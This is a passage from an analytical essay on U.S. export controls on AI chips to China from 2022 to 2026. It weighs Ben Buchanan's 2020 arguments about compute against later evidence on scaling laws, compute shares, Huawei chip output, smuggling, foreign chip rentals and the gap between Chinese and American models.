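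There is no comparable evidence that the essay itself caused the policy. No official quoted by The Wire China or ChinaTalk recalls changing position after reading it. Allen names CSET and the National Security Commission on AI as the most influential outside institutions but does not single out any publication. Buchanan mentions the essay to show what he believed in 2020. It may have helped spread the idea or establish him as someone worth hiring, but that is a guess. The Huawei precedent and the appointment of several like-minded people explain the policy well enough without it.

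### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, tightened the rule in October 2023. Its revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect that November. It stopped sales of the A800 and H800 and extended the chip restrictions to the foreign sites of companies based in China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had favoured that extension but wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip roughly equal to the A800. The White House and the other departments overruled her.

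In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and finally applied the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made advanced chipmaking equipment. But it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important foreign suppliers.

Policy became less consistent under President Trump's second administration. In May 2025 the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. It also banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then reversed the ban that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. According to The Wire China, controls that officials had defended on national security grounds became something to trade. Khan said that unlimited sales of the more powerful chip Nvidia hoped to sell next would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

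BIS then loosened its policy on the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. From 15 January 2026, officials would consider each application to sell it to China on its merits instead of presuming a refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States, and the buyer had to screen its customers so that banned organisations could not use the chips remotely.

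Chinese companies could also use American chips in other countries. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explained. Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres owned by others.

On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule on such rentals, which took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence under the rule if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in about 12 days, so the rule still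 allows what counted as a frontier project when Buchanan wrote. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

Two days after the announcement, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, put sales of these chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

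In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described two options, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly, but judged a middle course more likely. The dispute over equipment also continues. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), lists a bill before the Senate that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

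## What later evidence says about the essay's claims

### Compute and data after GPT-3

Buchanan thinks later events support his claims about compute. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that "for the past five years, the scaling laws have held", and he saw no sign of progress slowing. He is right if he means that labs kept getting better models by using more compute. But researchers corrected the 2020 scaling formulas two years later, and the correction gave data a larger role than his essay did.

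In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find which combination gave the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of compute. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text.

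Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training the two models took about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

Chinchilla had 20 tokens of text for each parameter. By that rule GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, needed 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and training on them would have taken nearly 12 times the compute. With the compute OpenAI actually used, the rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters and slightly more than a trillion tokens:

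6 × 51 billion × 1.02 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23

OpenAI had collected only about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, so data was a tighter limit in 2020 than either OpenAI or Buchanan had reason to think.

None of this supports Lee's argument about China, because the extra text comes mostly from web pages, books and computer code, not from bicycle rental records.

Careful selection of training text can also make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to data pruning and curation. This is good evidence against ranking compute above data, though it covers only some benchmarks and compares parameter counts rather than training compute.

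Labs have also learned to turn compute into training material. One model can write text, called synthetic data, for another to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Every attempt uses compute, so a lab with more chips can produce more examples. This kind of reinforcement learning works best in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. It is also harder to tell whether compute or data drives an improvement when the same chips supply both.

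The outputs of American models have become valuable data too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. Lee had expected China's data advantage to come from its own consumers.

Buchanan also assumed that training compute would keep growing very fast. Lohn and Musser warned in CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022) that it could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, and they were right about the pace. That rate would multiply compute by about 11.5 each year, whereas *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth for the most notable models at 4.1 times a year since 2010. Over eight years, the faster rate would multiply compute by about 300 million and the slower one by about 80,000.

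The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is still growing fast, having risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months over roughly the same period. The top labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if they take a larger share of that supply. After that, Epoch AI points out, they can keep up the pace only if the whole build-out, which already costs nearly $1 trillion a year, speeds up.

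### Who has the compute

Buchanan's claim that the United States leads in computing power has held up well. Seventy-two percent of the AI computing power put into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). Epoch AI worked partly from customs records, which are unreliable when traders hide where goods are going. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

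Other counts are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* surveyed large computing clusters and found about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest. Even if China's computing performance were twice the newest estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

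American allies matter more as suppliers of AI computing power than as owners of it. *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* (Capri, 2026) points out that, besides TSMC, Nvidia relies on the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung. But all countries other than the United States and China together hold only about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the October estimate.

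China's prospects depend heavily on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so Epoch AI also compares the totals in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's rated speed relative to an Nvidia H100. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's total computing power at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. These percentages probably overstate Huawei's usable computing power relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software makes poorer use of the hardware.

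Epoch AI calculated Huawei's total by adding up the memory Huawei could obtain. Chinese factories can supply high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects those stacks to run out this year. Buchanan's regret about acting late on memory therefore seems well founded.

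SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because a die also needs fast memory to become a finished AI chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still put Huawei's computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

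### Chinese models and the effect of the controls

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, shook American confidence in U.S. chip export controls. It rivalled then-leading American models, and DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips it used. Earlier that year, Meta had reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B.

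DeepSeek had clearly found large savings, but it still used a lot of compute. V3 applied 37 billion parameters to each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, or ten times GPT-3's total. The GPU-hours also leave out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did the work on American chips that the first version of the rule had let through. RAND says this error enabled DeepSeek's rise.

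More recent Chinese models are close to the American frontier but behind it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint study, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 performed far below the newest frontier models on tests of hacking ability.

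Others see a smaller gap. In a Rhodium Group study, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated the two sides' models at parity in August. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because when good models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, months of progress may add only a few points. Months are the more useful measure here, since Buchanan defends the lead in compute as a way to gain time. The source of each estimate also matters, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, and China Daily is a state newspaper.

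More efficient methods reduce the compute needed for any given level of performance, but they don't necessarily help a lab with fewer chips catch one with more. Osmonbekov reports that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with less compute, and some people conclude that efficiency beats export controls. Once somebody publishes an efficient method, however, American labs can adopt it too and run it on far more chips.

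Chinese companies still treat chips as a limit. In January 2026, the country's technology leaders were lowering expectations because of the compute gap, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Domestic chips have improved since then. The delivery company Meituan claims it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

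RAND explains how Chinese models can stay close to American ones with about a tenth of the world's compute. Training one flagship model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, so a shortage has more effect on other things, such as how many experiments labs can run and how many customers they can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fits RAND's explanation, though lower prices could also account for some of the gap. RAND's argument makes the controls hard to refute, because even if Chinese models catch up, supporters can say the controls are working in other ways.

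The controls also kept fewer chips from China than they appeared to. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI combined an estimate of chips leaving legitimate channels, based on indictments and press investigations, with an estimate of sales by dealers in China. Its range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. RAND reports that TSMC also made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for roughly a million H100-equivalents.

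Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only give a range for the amount, from the publicly known rentals to all the capacity that cloud companies had available. A strong Chinese model in these years is therefore weak evidence of what China could do if it were really cut off.

In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved simultaneously against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). Parekh thinks the American lead has grown from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. The Russian outlet BFM.ru (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the restrictions were slowing Chinese models.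 Such a slowdown would follow from Buchanan's argument, but CAISI had already measured an eight-month lag in the spring, and the crackdown on distillation makes it hard to say how much of any change is due to chips.

Buchanan conceded in 2020 that export controls might lead China to build up its own industry, and to some extent they have. After official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese labs that have to use Huawei's chips also expose faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable fast memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly that Huawei would still make only about 1 percent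 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory.

Selling China more chips probably would not have prevented this. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that controls on equipment hold Huawei back more than any lack of customers, and that Beijing would reserve some demand for Chinese chips anyway. The downside of selling is easier to estimate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

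To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to compare Chinese labs with similar labs that could buy chips freely. The lag alone is weak evidence, because labs in France and Japan also trailed the American leaders even though they could buy Nvidia's best chips. It would be better to compare Chinese labs that have large stockpiles or data centres abroad with those that do not, testing both groups' models before and after a change such as the November rule on rentals. The comparison would have to account for smuggled chips and distillation, and would need records of who rents computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs such customer information just to enforce its existing rules.

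### Energy, talent and the idea of a race

A lead in chips may not be enough even if the controls work. Goujon and colleagues rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and China as ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead in data centres fragile because limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition constrain new construction. Abundant electricity makes weaker chips more practical, though it cannot replace chips. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and more energy, to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s.

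Buchanan now accepts much of this. In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), written for *Foreign Affairs* with Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official, he still describes the inability to make enough advanced chips as China's "one devastating disadvantage", but most of the essay is about what the United States lacks. China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. Immigrants make up 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States, and the government has been making it harder for such people to come. Buchanan and Collins write that progress depends as much on talented people as on technology and computing power. Buchanan's 2020 triad did not include talent, which Allison and Schmidt had put first.

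The 50-gigawatt estimate comes from Anthropic, an AI company that Buchanan advises. He disclosed this role in the essay, and told ChinaTalk that he also advises other AI and cybersecurity companies. Transformer notes that Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter export controls. Buchanan held his views on compute before Anthropic existed, so the connection does not explain them, but he is no longer a disinterested judge of how well they have held up.

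Critics also question whether China is in the race that Washington describes. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The plan is about spreading AI through the economy. Beijing also hasn't tried to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, and CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a $295 billion Chinese plan for AI infrastructure in 2026.

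The controls may be part of the reason China's goals are more modest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would not make sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, those goals are poor evidence that the controls were unnecessary.

*The Myth of the AI Race*, also in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, and CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* expects several centres of power. These objections challenge the subtitle of Buchanan's essay more than its argument. *The Myth of the AI Race* even calls compute the most significant American advantage for now.

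Buchanan, too, now describes more than one race. He told ChinaTalk that the United States and China compete to build the best models, spread them around the world and use them in national security, and that compute helps most with building the models. He would give the United States "zero points" if it wasted the time that its lead in compute provides. He may even understate how much chips help outside the laboratory. Every answer a model gives a customer takes computing power, so by RAND's reasoning a shortage of chips limits how widely China can offer its models abroad, however good they are.
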